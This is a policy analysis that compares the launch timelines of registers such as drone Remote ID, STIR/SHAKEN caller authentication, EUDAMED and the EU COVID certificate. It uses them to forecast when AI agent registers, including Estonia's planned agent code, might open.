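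In July 2016, Congress ordered the FAA to develop Remote ID for drones. The agency published its rule four and a half years later, in January 2021. Manufacturers had until 16 September 2022 to build Remote ID into new drones, and owners had until 16 September 2023 to equip old ones, according to the US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2021).

The rule specified what a drone had to transmit but left the technical method to a standard that the FAA would accept (FAA, 2023). In August 2022, five weeks before the manufacturers' deadline, the FAA accepted a standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. It then announced that it would be lenient with manufacturers who missed the deadline, and a year later it did the same for owners. The FAA's *Remote ID Announcement Talking Points* (2023) cites the short supply and high price of broadcast modules, and the agency's own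 slowness in approving flying sites. Full enforcement began on 16 March 2024 (FAA, 2024), almost eight years after Congress gave the order.

By the definition of launch used for the identity systems, Remote ID launched in autumn 2022, when people could first buy a compliant drone. Its coverage is unknown because the FAA does not appear to have published the share of drones that comply. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that police, who were meant to be among the main users, needed more federal support to use the signal at all.

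### How a phone company vouches for a call

Caller ID is easy to fake because the telephone network passes on whatever number the calling side supplies. STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of technical standards, lets phone companies vouch for the number by attaching a signature.

Suppose a clinic phones a patient. The clinic's phone company creates a small file containing the clinic's number, the company's own name and a grade, signs it with a secret key and sends it along with the call. The patient's phone company uses the matching public key to check that the file is genuine, and can label or block calls that look suspicious. Grade A means the clinic's phone company knows its customer and knows that the customer may use the number. Grade B means it knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number, and grade C means it knows only where the call entered its network.

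The system also has to stop fraudsters from posing as phone companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, describes the arrangement in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). A governing body sets the policy, an administrator gives each approved phone company a token, and the company exchanges the token for a certificate from one of 11 certification authorities. Certificates expire, so a company has to keep proving that it is entitled to one.

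Industry had done most of this before Congress acted. Engineers published the main protocol in 2018. That year phone companies also set up the governing body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), after the FCC's chairman endorsed an advisory group's report in May. One reason for leaving it to industry was that companies could react quickly, according to STI-GA (2026). In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, a law against robocalls. FCC Commissioner Olivia Trusty (2026) recalls that it called for "speedy implementation". The large carriers had to sign calls on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, 18 months after the law. Some calls were signed earlier, but this report treats the deadline as the launch date because from that day customers of all the large carriers could expect signed calls.

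Coverage grew much more slowly. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, has tracked signed calls since April 2021 using data from the phone companies that are its customers. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) reports that 42.3% of calls arrived with a signature that month, and its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports 54.8%. If both figures are right, signed calls passed the halfway mark in mid-2026, about five years after launch. But the 12-point jump in four months may partly come from a change in TransNexus' customers.

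Old equipment explains much of the gap. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, so a call that crosses an older exchange loses its signature, even if the caller's company signed it. Eight parties raised this problem in comments to the FCC, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. Among the largest carriers, which have mostly replaced their old exchanges, 84% of calls were signed and verified in the first half of 2025, according to the telecoms data firm TNS (2025). The FCC also gave some carriers extra time, and in May 2026 it proposed to end those extensions.

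A signature is also only as reliable as the phone company that signs the call. In TransNexus's data, robocalls made up 1.6% of grade A calls, against 3.2% of all calls, so the top grade is somewhat informative. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. A phone company earns money from the customer it is grading, so it has a reason to grade generously. An AI company that vouched for its own users' agents would have the same conflict of interest.

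### Europe's medical device database

EUDAMED is the EU's database of medical devices, from sticking plasters to pacemakers. A manufacturer registers, and a national authority checks the entry before the manufacturer gets a registration number. The manufacturer then gives each product a unique code and enters the product in the database. The code follows a numbering system run by a private body such as GS1, the organisation behind shop barcodes. The laboratory or other independent body that certified the product adds its certificate. A regulator who hears of a faulty device can use the code to find the maker and the certificate.

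The European Commission proposed the rules in September 2012, and the EU adopted them in April 2017, aiming to have the database ready by March 2020. In October 2019 the Commission moved the date to May 2022, which it also missed. Companies could voluntarily register themselves from December 2020 and their devices from October 2021. Meanwhile, national authorities kept their own reporting channels open. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the result as legal uncertainty, parallel systems and considerable extra work for manufacturers.

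The Commission finally declared four of the six modules functional in November 2025, and they became compulsory on 28 May 2026, according to the Austrian regulator BASG (*Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED*, 2025). The modules for reporting incidents and for clinical studies were still to follow (Osborne Clarke, *EU triggers mandatory Eudamed use for diagnostics and medtech from May 2026*, 2025). Manufacturers had until 28 November 2026 to enter older devices (DNV, *EUDAMED mandatory use*), so it is too early to measure coverage.

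EUDAMED's schedule ratio is 1.2 if measured to when manufacturers could register a device, and 1.8 if measured to when they had to. The database was due 90 months after the 2012 proposal, but registration opened after 108 months and became mandatory after 164.

The law caused some of the delay. It originally required the whole database to pass an audit before any part of it became compulsory, so the slowest module held up the others. An amendment in 2024 let the Commission release the modules one at a time, and the first four passed their audits in about a year and a half.

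### The American ownership register

The fourth system worked on its first day, but the government then dismantled most of it. To stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies, the Corporate Transparency Act of 1 January 2021 required most small American companies to give the Treasury the name, birth date, address and identity document of everyone who controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) kept the reports in a private database that approved agencies could search.

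FinCEN published its reporting rule in September 2022 and promised to open the filing system on 1 January 2024. Two weeks before that date, someone complained to the Treasury's inspector general that the system did not exist yet. It opened on schedule, exactly three years after the law was enacted, according to the Treasury OIG's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026).

On 3 December 2024, four weeks before most companies had to file, a federal judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide, and a second judge suspended the reporting rule in January. Higher courts and the judges themselves had lifted both orders by 18 February 2025. But on 2 March the Treasury, under a new administration, stopped enforcing the law against American companies, and on 26 March it exempted them. The exemption cut the number of companies covered from about 32.5 million to about 124,000, according to GAO's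 *Illicit Finance* (2026).

In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the data it held on Americans, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. If they win, the reporting requirement could return.

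The Treasury bases its case on the burden to companies. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that first reports would cost companies $21.7 billion in labour in the first year, or about $670 each. FinCEN argues that most of these companies are honest small businesses and that banks will still ask new customers who owns them. The states argue that Congress meant to cover exactly the companies that the Treasury exempted. FinCEN conceded that an earlier Treasury review had called the lack of timely ownership data a key weakness in the defences against money laundering. It also conceded that its own estimates of the data's value were partly speculative.

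Nobody had much chance to measure that value. FinCEN gave six law enforcement agencies access to the database in a pilot. Their searches fell sharply in October 2024, and three of the six had left by early 2026. FinCEN had planned to open the database in five phases by spring 2025, but by March 2026 it had signed one agreement under the second phase.

Whether the register reached general use depends on which companies are counted. In March 2026 it held about 16.4 million reports, equal to 50% of the number of companies originally covered, though some may be updates from companies that had already filed. About 15,000 came from foreign companies, equal to 12% of the companies still covered. So the register either just reached general use before the government abandoned it, or is now a small system with low coverage. Either way, almost nobody consulted the millions of reports that American companies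 filed.

### A company code, and its operator's plan for agents

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, regulators struggled to work out which firms were exposed to it, partly because the same company appeared under different names in different databases. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) addresses this by giving each company a single 20-character code that is used everywhere. An approved issuer checks the applicant against official records, such as a business register, and publishes the entry, which the company renews every year.

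The closest thing the LEI has to a founding law is the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the American financial reform that set up a Treasury office to standardise data. That office proposed the code in November 2010, and companies could first get interim versions in August 2012. The G20 governments backed the scheme, and a foundation, GLEIF, has run it since 2014.

Companies adopted Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs) mostly because the parties that rely on them required them. Regulators require an LEI in reports on derivatives and many other trades, so firms that trade have one and most others do not. About three million LEIs exist worldwide, while the American ownership register alone once covered more than ten times as many companies.

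GLEIF launched a digital version of the LEI, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), in 2022, according to Web of Trust's *GLEIF*, and began promoting it for AI agents in 2026. GLEIF (2026), a discussion paper on payments by agents, argues that digital identity alone is not enough, because a payment firm also needs to know which organisation stands behind an agent and what authority that organisation delegated to it. The reason, according to a blog post by the foundation's chief executive, *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026), is that when an agent books a flight or transfers money for a company, the transaction looks ordinary from outside.

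The proposed solution is a chain of credentials. The company holds a vLEI, one of its officers holds a credential showing authority to act for the company, and the officer issues a credential to the agent. A bank that deals with the agent can follow the chain back to the company. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026) describes how to build this into a communication protocol for agents, but it is an early draft that its author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. GLEIF has also tested vLEIs with the Bank for International Settlements, according to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*. That test covered financial data that banks share across borders, so it provides little evidence about agents.

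GLEIF would gain from this idea, since each company wanting a credential for its agents would first need an LEI. The idea still has merit, because the issuers, the database and the yearly checks already exist. It would also cover companies, which the first stage of Estonia's plan leaves out. It would not help Kadri, the taxpayer with the kindergarten fees, because private individuals cannot get an LEI for their personal affairs.

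### What these systems have in common with an agent register

In all five, firms do most of the enrolling. Hundreds of millions of Americans make phone calls, but only phone companies had to change anything, and the seven largest carriers account for a large part of the traffic. Drone buyers get Remote ID when they buy a new drone. Agent credentials could spread in the same way, because a handful of AI companies supply the most popular agents. If those companies attached a credential to every request their agents made, most consumers' agents would have one within weeks. Estonia's October draft instead asks each resident to register, which makes it more like an identity card.

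The second similarity is that the credential is mostly software. Signing phone calls did not require mailing out 300 million cards, and some drone makers added Remote ID to existing models with an update. Where hardware was needed, as with the broadcast modules for older drones, supply was immediately a problem.

Deployment speed depends on when private standards are ready. The phone companies met an 18-month deadline because engineers had finished the main standards before Congress passed the law. Drone makers got their accepted standard five weeks before their own deadline. An agent register for one resident at one tax board looks more like the phone case, since services can build on OAuth and existing mandates. Chains of agents across several firms look more like the drone case, since Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for them.

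Old equipment is also a problem for agents, though it is harder to see. Just as an old telephone exchange can drop a call's signature, a bank or government agency website may be unable to read an agent's credential. The agent would then sign in with its user's password, as it does today. Coverage would therefore depend on the websites slowest to upgrade, even if every AI company cooperated.

### From law to launch

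The table gives the dates for all five. Launch is the first day a firm could register or an owner could buy a compliant drone. For phone calls, it is the day by which the large carriers had to sign calls.

| System | Decision | Law | Promised launch | Launch | Decision to launch | Law to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Entity Identifier | November 2010 | July 2010 (nearest equivalent) | Unclear | August 2012 | 21 months | 25 months |
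| Ownership register (US) | January 2021 | January 2021 | January 2024 | January 2024 | 36 months | 36 months |
| Caller authentication (US) | May 2018 | December 2019 | June 2021 | June 2021 | 37 months | 18 months |
| Drone Remote ID (US) | July 2016 | July 2016 | September 2022 | Autumn 2022 | About 74 months | About 74 months |
| EUDAMED (EU) | September 2012 | April 2017 | March 2020 | October 2021 | 108 months | 54 months |
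| Median | | | | | 37 months | 36 months |

The median time from law to launch is 36 months, and it is fairly stable because two systems were well below it and two well above. The LEI's legal date is debatable, but any starting point that gives it three years or less leaves the median unchanged. Using the date when use became compulsory as the launch date for EUDAMED and Remote ID would also leave it unchanged, because both are already above the median and would only move later. Dating the launch of caller authentication from the first signed calls would not change it either, and would lower the median time from decision to launch by only a month.

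Measured from law to launch, the registers were no faster than the five national identity systems, which took a median of 32 months. That median includes India, which launched Aadhaar five and a half years before its law, and it falls to about two years if Estonia's period starts with its act on digital signatures.

Measured from the decision, these registers look faster than identity systems, with a median of 37 months against 54. Some of that difference comes from how the United States legislates. Congress ordered drone identification and the ownership register by statute, so the decision and the law fall on the same day, while Germany and Japan debated their schemes for years between deciding and legislating. The sample is also only five registers, and leaving one out moves the median to between 36 and 56 months, so it could easily be as long as the identity systems' median. A forecaster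 should not give an agent register an earlier date just because it enrols machines.

The time to general use may be shorter than for the identity systems. Phone calls passed the halfway mark about five years after launch, against a median of 6.75 years for those systems. But this is a single case with a doubtful last step, and the time is longer if counted from the first signed calls. Drones and devices have no coverage figures for comparison.

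### What an agent can do that a drone cannot

The strongest reason to distrust this comparison is that drones, devices and companies keep a stable identity long enough for someone to register them. A drone is one object with one serial number, and a company exists because somebody filed papers with a state. An agent, by contrast, is a set of files and instructions that its user can copy, change or move to a server in another country in seconds.

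Copying an agent breaks the link between a register entry and the agent it describes. If Kadri's agent holds the key to its code and she or a thief copies the files, the original and the copy can both present the same valid code, and the tax board cannot tell them apart. Keeping the key in protected hardware or using credentials that expire within minutes helps, but each makes the system harder to build. A register can also identify only the principal, as Estonia plans, without trying to tell one agent from another.

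A medical device manufacturer that significantly changes a certified product may have to get it assessed again before selling it, and this slow process keeps EUDAMED's entries roughly accurate. AI companies replace the model behind an agent without outside approval, so an entry describing the agent's version or abilities would go out of date almost immediately. This is another reason to record only who is responsible for the agent.

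Agents that run abroad are the hardest to cover. The American ownership register covers a foreign company only if it registers to do business in the United States. Phone calls from abroad have to enter through an American carrier, which the FCC can require to sign them, though the receiver often learns little more from the signature's grade than where the call came in. But a request from an agent on a foreign server goes directly to the tax board's website, where it looks like one from any other visitor.

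Of the five, phone calls are the most like agents, because a fraudster can create millions of either, from anywhere, at almost no cost. Under STIR/SHAKEN, phone companies sign each call as it is made and hold one another responsible for the signature. They never tried to list callers. If agent registers develop in the same way, with services checking signed requests instead of looking up individual agents, then the record of STIR/SHAKEN deserves more weight than the other four. It launched quickly on existing standards, but for years afterward about half of the traffic arrived without a signature.

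Whether a system is compulsory also affects how long adoption might take. Governments made four of the systems compulsory for the firms concerned, and regulators made the LEI compulsory for many trades, while Estonia's code is optional. An optional register might open sooner, because nobody has to wait for the last firm to be ready, but it might also fill up more slowly.

The list contains only systems that launched, so it has the same selection bias as the five national identity schemes. The 36 months therefore describe how long a register takes if it launches, but not how likely it is to launch. Risk may also remain after launch, since the ownership register opened on time but lost 99% of its companies 15 months later.

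## Systems launched within months, and whether AI makes that normal

The five registers took a median of 37 months from decision to launch, and the five national identity systems took 54. Governments have occasionally needed only a few months. The best examples are the EU Digital COVID Certificate and Ukraine's Diia app, which both launched before AI agents could do serious programming. An optimist could therefore expect agent registers to routinely open within months.

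### The EU Digital COVID Certificate

The certificate was a QR code, on paper or on a phone, which proved that its holder had been vaccinated against COVID-19, had recently tested negative or had previously been infected. The European Commission proposed it on 17 March 2021. Seven countries were using it by 1 June, eleven weeks later and a month before the EU's end-of-June deadline. Ireland, the last of the 27 member states, connected on 14 July after a cyberattack on its health service delayed it.

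Parliament and the member states adopted the regulation just as quickly, on 14 June, less than three months after the proposal. EU laws agreed at first reading take almost 18 months on average. These dates come from the European Court of Auditors' *Tools facilitating travel within the EU during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023), an audit of four pandemic IT tools.

Much of the work began before the proposal. National health officials had discussed vaccination certificates since November 2020 in the eHealth Network, a forum that EU law had created in 2011, and Estonia had shown them a pilot. On 10 December, the Council called for a common approach, and the system launched just under six months later.

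The Commission also drew on its existing gateway for national contact-tracing apps and kept the same contractor. It bought the work under framework contracts from before the pandemic, so it held no tender. It skipped the impact assessment that normally precedes a new regulation. According to Europe Direct's *EU Digital COVID Certificate*, T-Systems and SAP built the new gateway, and the technical work ran in parallel with the legislation.

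Suppose Kadri gets vaccinated in Tallinn and flies to Lisbon. The Estonian system puts her details into a QR code and signs it with a private key, much as a phone company signs a call. Estonia sends the matching public key through the gateway in Luxembourg to Portugal's server, which sends it to the phones of people who check certificates. An official in Lisbon scans Kadri's code, and the app checks the signature without contacting Estonia. If she had altered the date of her vaccination, the check would fail.

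The gateway therefore held issuers' keys and no personal data. States could connect agents in a similar way, by exchanging the keys of whoever vouches for them. But a certificate records a past event, whereas a person can withdraw an agent's mandate at any moment. Withdrawal was the weak part of the COVID system. Countries had no common way to share lists of cancelled certificates until March 2022, and officials struggled to find the right contact abroad when fraud came to light. The Commission had no power to inspect national systems. In one country outside the EU, a flaw let intruders create a small number of valid certificates.

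Countries accepted one another's certificates partly because the regulation required any state that chose to demand proof from travellers to accept every other state's certificates. They also wanted summer tourists, and a national certificate might not be accepted abroad. Joining was cheap. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2021) describes the free software the Commission published for issuing, storing and checking certificates, and the Commission also gave states €16.7 million in grants. Countries outside the EU had to pass the same technical tests as members, and the Commission asked them to accept EU certificates in return. By December 2022, 49 non-EU countries and territories had joined.

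Member states had issued 437 million vaccination certificates, one for each dose, by 13 October 2021, less than five months after launch. If every holder had two, about 218 million people had certificates, roughly half of the EU's population. No other system in this report reached general use so quickly.

The audit also covers three other tools that the EU paid for in the same emergency.

| Tool | EU funding | First used | Use |
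|---|---|---|---|
| COVID certificate | €50 million | June 2021 | All 27 states; 1.7 billion certificates by March 2022 |
| Contact-tracing gateway | €16.8 million | October 2020 | 19 states; 83% of the data came from Germany |
| Platform for exchanging passenger forms | €2.9 million | July 2021 | 256 forms by February 2022 |
| Digital passenger form | €1.3 million | May 2021 | Four states; 92% of the forms were Italian |

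The exchange platform cost about €11,000 for each form it carried. Spain, Greece and Ireland had introduced their own digital passenger forms by August 2020, while the Commission and member states were still discussing a common one, and most countries saw no reason to switch. All four tools were urgent and had funding, but only the certificate gave countries something they could not build alone.

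The certificate did not last because it was no longer needed. No member state required it for travel within the EU after August 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022), and the law expired on 30 June 2023 after one extension.

### Ukraine's Diia app

Ukraine's Diia app shows a person's official documents on a phone and gives access to government services. Volodymyr Zelensky campaigned for president in 2019 on the idea of a "state in a smartphone". His government created a digital ministry that September and presented Diia on the 27th, according to Ukrinform's *Ministry of Digital Transformation*. Zelensky launched the app on 6 February 2020, just over four months later.

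The groundwork for Diia took much longer. Ingram and Vora (2024), in *Ukraine*, call the country's digitisation a decade in the making. It began in 2012 with Estonian advisers, and by 2018 Ukraine had Trembita, a data exchange modelled on Estonia's X-tee and built on technology from Cybernetica. Diia displays data from existing registers and keeps no personal records of its own, so its first version didn't need a new population register or an enrolment campaign.

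The app also had unusual political support. The minister responsible for it, Mykhailo Fedorov, had run Zelensky's online campaign and built the ministry's staff almost from scratch, according to OSW's *The digitisation of Ukraine* (2021). Every other ministry got a deputy minister for digital matters. The pandemic then weakened officials' resistance to remote services, and American, British and Swiss grants paid for some of the work.

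Ukraine settled part of the law after launching Diia. Digital passports and identity cards became fully equivalent to physical ones on 23 August 2021, 18 months after the launch. On the app's first anniversary, Global Voices' *Security concerns and legal ambiguities threaten the future* (2021) reported that IT specialists and digital rights groups were urging the government to take the risks more seriously. Diia took 23 months if the launch is dated to when the documents gained full legal force.

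Unlike the COVID certificate, Diia kept gaining new uses. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukrainians used it to register as displaced and to claim money for damaged homes. By December 2023 it had 19.8 million users, equal to about half of Ukraine's 2021 population of 38 million, so it reached general use within four years. The state-backed UNITED24 Media's *Kyiv Beats Berlin and Paris as Ukraine Ranks Second in Europe* reported more than 24.8 million users in 2026.

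Estonia's attempt to copy Diia shows that having the software was not enough for a fast launch. Estonia piloted an app based on Diia in January 2023, and ERR News' *mRiik digital identity app to drop this summer, amendments needed for use* reported that people would be able to download it that summer. But Biometric Update's *Estonia outlines procurement plans for digital ID app* explains that the documents it displayed could not legally prove anyone's identity. The Ukrainian design also did not fit Estonian systems well. A contractor completed the first phase of a new version in four months, according to Trade with Estonia's *When the state fits in your pocket*. The app opened in December 2024, parliament changed the law on 4 June 2025, and people could use the app to prove their identity from that July, 30 months after the pilot.

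Estonia was slower than Ukraine, although it had better registers and could borrow a working design. This was mainly because it changed the law first and had no urgent need to hurry, since Estonians already carried identity cards. In 2026 few people were using the new function, according to ERR News' *State app's identity verification function struggles to attract users*.

### Fifty countries in five years

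The "50-in-5" campaign aims to make fast delivery normal. It began in November 2023 with 11 countries, including Estonia, Ethiopia and Singapore. Its goal, according to an organiser quoted by The Sociable, is for 50 countries to have "designed, launched, and scaled" at least one shared digital system for identity, payments or data exchange within five years.

Another 11 countries joined in 2025, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *2025 DPG Ecosystem Report*. Benin, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea joined in June 2026. At least 25 countries, not counting any that joined in 2024, had signed up after 31 of the campaign's 60 months, which looks like good progress.

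These figures count members, but the target is working systems. Estonia had already met the goal when it joined, because it had run a data exchange for two decades. Benin already had a national digital ID but was still building its systems when it joined, according to Biometric Update's *Benin joins 50-in-5 as digital identity, DPI strategy advances*. The campaign could reach 50 countries by November 2028 without any of them having built a system faster than it would have anyway. A better test would count how many members without a system in 2023 had one in general use five years later.

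### What the fast cases share

The COVID certificate and Diia both drew on existing records and started with a narrow function. The certificate only showed a person's COVID status, and Diia's early versions mainly displayed documents. Both also had backing from the top of government and immediately offered people something they wanted.

The slower cases suggest that the absence of an existing alternative matters most. The EU's passenger form was narrow and urgent and had official support, but countries already had their own forms. Estonia's copy of Diia drew on excellent registers, but it duplicated a card that people already owned.

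Estonia's planned agent code has the registers it needs, a narrow first stage and the prime minister's support, but its immediate benefit is less obvious. Kadri can already give an agent her PIN and have it file her tax return, and registering the agent would protect her from a danger she may never have noticed. The government could still launch the code quickly, but people might not use it.

People remember the certificate and Diia because they were fast, so these two cases show that governments can launch systems quickly but give little evidence of how likely that is. The EU's four pandemic tools are a fairer sample because the auditors examined all of them. All four opened within about a year of the decision to build them, but only one achieved wide use.

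### How much time faster software saves

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Nobody seems to have measured how this affects the launch dates of government systems, so any estimate has to start from how much of a timetable is software work.

Suppose software takes up a share s of the timetable and AI makes it k times faster. The other work still takes 1 − s, and the software now takes s/k, so the new timetable as a fraction of the old one is

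(1 − s) + s/k

If software is 30% of the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the programme would take 0.7 + 0.03, or 73%, of the original time. A 54-month programme would take about 39 months. Even if the software took no time, the programme would still take about 38.

Governments don't publish s, but their schedules allow rough estimates.

| Schedule | Time for software | Total time | s | Time left if software is 3 times faster | Time left if 10 times faster |
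|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's state app, pilot to identity checks | 4 months | 30 months | 13% | 91% | 88% |
| Germany's identity card, decision to launch | 17 months | 68 months | 25% | 83% | 78% |
| US ownership register, law to launch | 15 months | 36 months | 42% | 72% | 63% |
| COVID certificate, proposal to launch | 40 days | 76 days | 53% | 65% | 53% |
| Ordinary government IT project, decision to completion | 35 months | 52 months | 67% | 55% | 39% |

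The Estonian share is probably too low because it includes only the first phase of development. The others are probably too high because they count all the time between the final law, rule or specification and the launch. During that time, Germany, for example, also had to prepare its card offices. The last row combines figures from two countries, adding the 17 months that Danish ministries spend preparing a project to the 35 months that American public projects last on average. It also treats everything after the preparation as software work.

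A tenfold speed-up would therefore cut the 54-month median for identity systems to 48 months if it applied to the same share of the time as in Estonia, or to 34 months with the ownership register's share. Tenfold is also generous, because programmers on a government system spend much of their time connecting it to old databases, correcting records and testing it with real users, and AI may not speed up all of that equally. The column for a threefold speed-up gives a more cautious estimate.

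The formula assumes that tasks happen one after another. When they overlap, faster programming may save no time, because the project still has to wait for the slowest task. Germany's wallet developers were working without a final security guideline, which faster programming would not have produced.

The formula can also understate the gain, because programming takes up a larger share of projects that run late. A 24-month plan might include seven months of programming, or 29%. If the programming takes 21 months instead, the project lasts 38 months and the share rises to 55%. Programming ten times faster would cut that project to about 19 months. AI could therefore reduce the number of very late projects more than it shortens a typical one, as long as the code it writes does not create new faults.

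Ukraine offers some evidence of what making software easier to build achieves by itself. The government estimated that 80% of its 400 registers, or about 320, ran on outdated technology, often spreadsheets or paper. It introduced Diia.Engine, a tool for building registers with little programming. By June 2026, almost two and a half years after Ingram and Vora described the tool, agencies had built 60 registers on it, according to the Ukrainian news site Ukrainianwall. Even if all 60 replaced outdated registers, that is less than a fifth of the backlog. Programming was evidently not the only obstacle, although the war must explain some of the delay and Diia.Engine is not an AI agent.

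### Whether AI can speed up the rest

Besides writing code, AI can draft bills and tender documents, compare bids, write tests and check a system against security requirements. Each kind of work would have its own speed-up. The new timetable, as a fraction of the original, would be the sum of each kind of work's original share divided by its speed-up.

Suppose 30% of a timetable is software work that becomes ten times faster, and another 30% is drafting, buying, testing and certifying that becomes three times faster. The remaining 40% is consultations, votes, court cases and notice periods, which take as long as before. The new timetable is 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.40, or 53% of the original, so a 54-month programme would take about 29 months. The shares are invented, but they illustrate how AI could nearly halve a timetable without shortening its political and legal steps.

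Some of these steps can be much shorter, since the EU passed its COVID certificate law in a sixth of the usual time without AI. But the EU saved time partly by leaving steps out, including the tender and the impact assessment. Kenya's High Court ruled the roll-out of the Huduma Namba unlawful because officials had not assessed its impact on data protection. AI could write such an assessment in an hour, but people would still need weeks to read it, dispute it and answer for it.

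Courts and voters can take years to approve a system, however quickly it is built. India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar eight years after its launch, and Swiss voters delayed their country's e-ID by at least five years. Estonia had a prototype for voting by phone in May 2025, but its electoral committee narrowly decided against using it in that autumn's local elections because of doubts about how to audit the votes, according to Baltic News' *Estonia's mobile voting delayed by auditing concerns*. Better programmers would not have changed the committee's decision unless they could also make the system easier to audit.

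AI can also delay a launch. Switzerland postponed its e-ID in June 2026 because advances in AI required extra security measures. An agent register would face the same attacks, and its designers would have to defend it against AI that improves while they are building it.

Trust is the hardest factor to include in the formula. In Britain, support for digital ID fell sharply after the 2025 announcement. A faster build might have given people a working system before opinion turned, as happened in India. It might equally have given opponents stronger grounds to complain about haste. The British committee blamed a rushed announcement, which suggests the second outcome was more likely there.

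AI probably does shorten these programmes, by perhaps a tenth to a third if it speeds up only the software and by up to half if it also speeds up the paperwork. Getting from 54 months to four would take finished groundwork and a government willing to launch before it had settled the law, as Ukraine had in 2019.

### Private firms first, states second

Governments could avoid much of the wait if companies built identity systems for AI agents and governments then accepted them. The standards and software would already exist, so governments would mostly need to choose which credentials to trust and change the rules to allow them.

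Governments have relied on privately built systems before. American phone companies built most of the system for signing calls before Congress required it, and the large carriers met an 18-month deadline. Estonians signed in to the tax board with bank codes for years before they made much use of the state's ID card, and they can now use Smart-ID, an app from a private company. GOV.UK Verify is the main cautionary example. It relied on private identity providers and never attracted enough users or departments.

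Firms already offer ways to identify and check AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues describe one group of companies that track which agents a business runs and another that issues or checks credentials. Vouched, for example, sells "Know Your Agent" checks modelled on banks' customer checks, and HUMAN Security helps websites tell an authorised agent from a malicious bot. McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* that in September 2026 the company code foundation GLEIF, the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for passwordless sign-in, and the biometrics firm iProov were all working on ways to verify agents or to get human approval for what they do.

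Otsuka and colleagues found that the products use incompatible formats and rely on different authorities. They also assessed ten standards, laws and guidelines for agent identity and rated only one as ready for production. It gives each running program a short-lived certificate, which proves what the program is but not what it may do. A tax board that accepted one firm's credential today would be favoring that firm in an unsettled market. If it waited for a common standard instead, it would be in the same position as the states that waited for REAL ID's regulations.

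Private credentials also need a link to public records. A firm can confirm that an agent belongs to one of its customers, but the tax board must know that the customer is Kadri and that she allowed the agent to file. Estonia could supply that link through the personal code and its mandate register. Other firms could then compete to provide the secure credential that Cybernetica found missing from the October draft. In a country without a common personal code, such as Britain, the tax authority would face the same problem of matching people to their records that hurt Verify.

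Ukraine has taken a different shortcut by supplying the agent itself. In May 2026 it added one to Diia that can produce residence records and pay traffic fines, and 3 million people used it in the first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*. The state runs both the agent and the service, and the user has already signed in, so nobody has to prove whose agent it is. This makes the system quick to launch, but it doesn't help people who want to choose their own agent.

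Only a legislature or a court can settle who pays when an agent goes beyond its mandate. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues had found no jurisdiction with rules on liability for autonomous agents. If Kadri's agent claims a false deduction using a credential from a private firm, the firm, the agent's developer and Kadri could each blame the others.

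## A worked forecast for AI agent registers

The dates from earlier programmes are enough for a rough forecast. The probabilities below are original calculations from those dates as of 5 December 2026, and some inputs are judgements.

### Three events to forecast

The first event is Estonia opening its agent code to the public, so that a resident can register an agent and use the code at a real service, such as the tax board.

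The second event is that one of nine large countries launches an agent register that is open to the general public or required by law. The nine are the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. The American intelligence agencies' identity service would not count, because it covers only the government's own agents.

The third event is that such a register reaches general use in one of the nine, meaning half of the people and firms it was built for have enrolled.

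### Estonia's code

Estonia has promised no launch date, so the calculation uses April 2028, 22 months after the decision. The Estonian Information System Authority is due to finish its project on how agencies handle agents that month, but it has promised only a pilot by then, so the date is generous to the government.

According to the schedule curve for IT projects, the chance that a completed project takes more than x times its planned duration is s × (x/1.08)^−2.3, where s is the share of projects in the late tail. That share is between 48% and 69%, and this calculation uses 58%. The end of 2030 is 54 months after the decision, or 2.45 times the planned duration. The chance of taking longer is 0.58 × (2.45/1.08)^−2.3, or 9%, so 91% of completed projects would have launched by then.

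A launch by the end of 2027 would require the project to finish early, and the curve does not cover projects that do. About 42% of projects finish before the tail begins. If half of those finish early enough, the chance of a launch by then is about 20%, but this estimate is little more than a guess.

The bill must also pass the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament. Estonia votes in March 2027, and any bill not passed by the end of the parliamentary term lapses. That leaves less than four months, including the winter break, for three readings. The Riigikogu can move quickly. It once passed 28 acts in a single sitting, though that count leaves out bills that failed. The Riigikogu's *PÕSK protokoll nr 171* (2026), the minutes of a committee meeting on 4 June, lists preparations for the second reading of another government bill amending the Public Information Act, so the agent code would not be an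 unusual kind of amendment.

But no ministry approved the October draft, and Cybernetica's security objections remain. DigiconAsia listed two questions that were still open in June, either of which could delay a committee: what the authorities do when an agent exceeds its permissions, and who is liable in a dispute.

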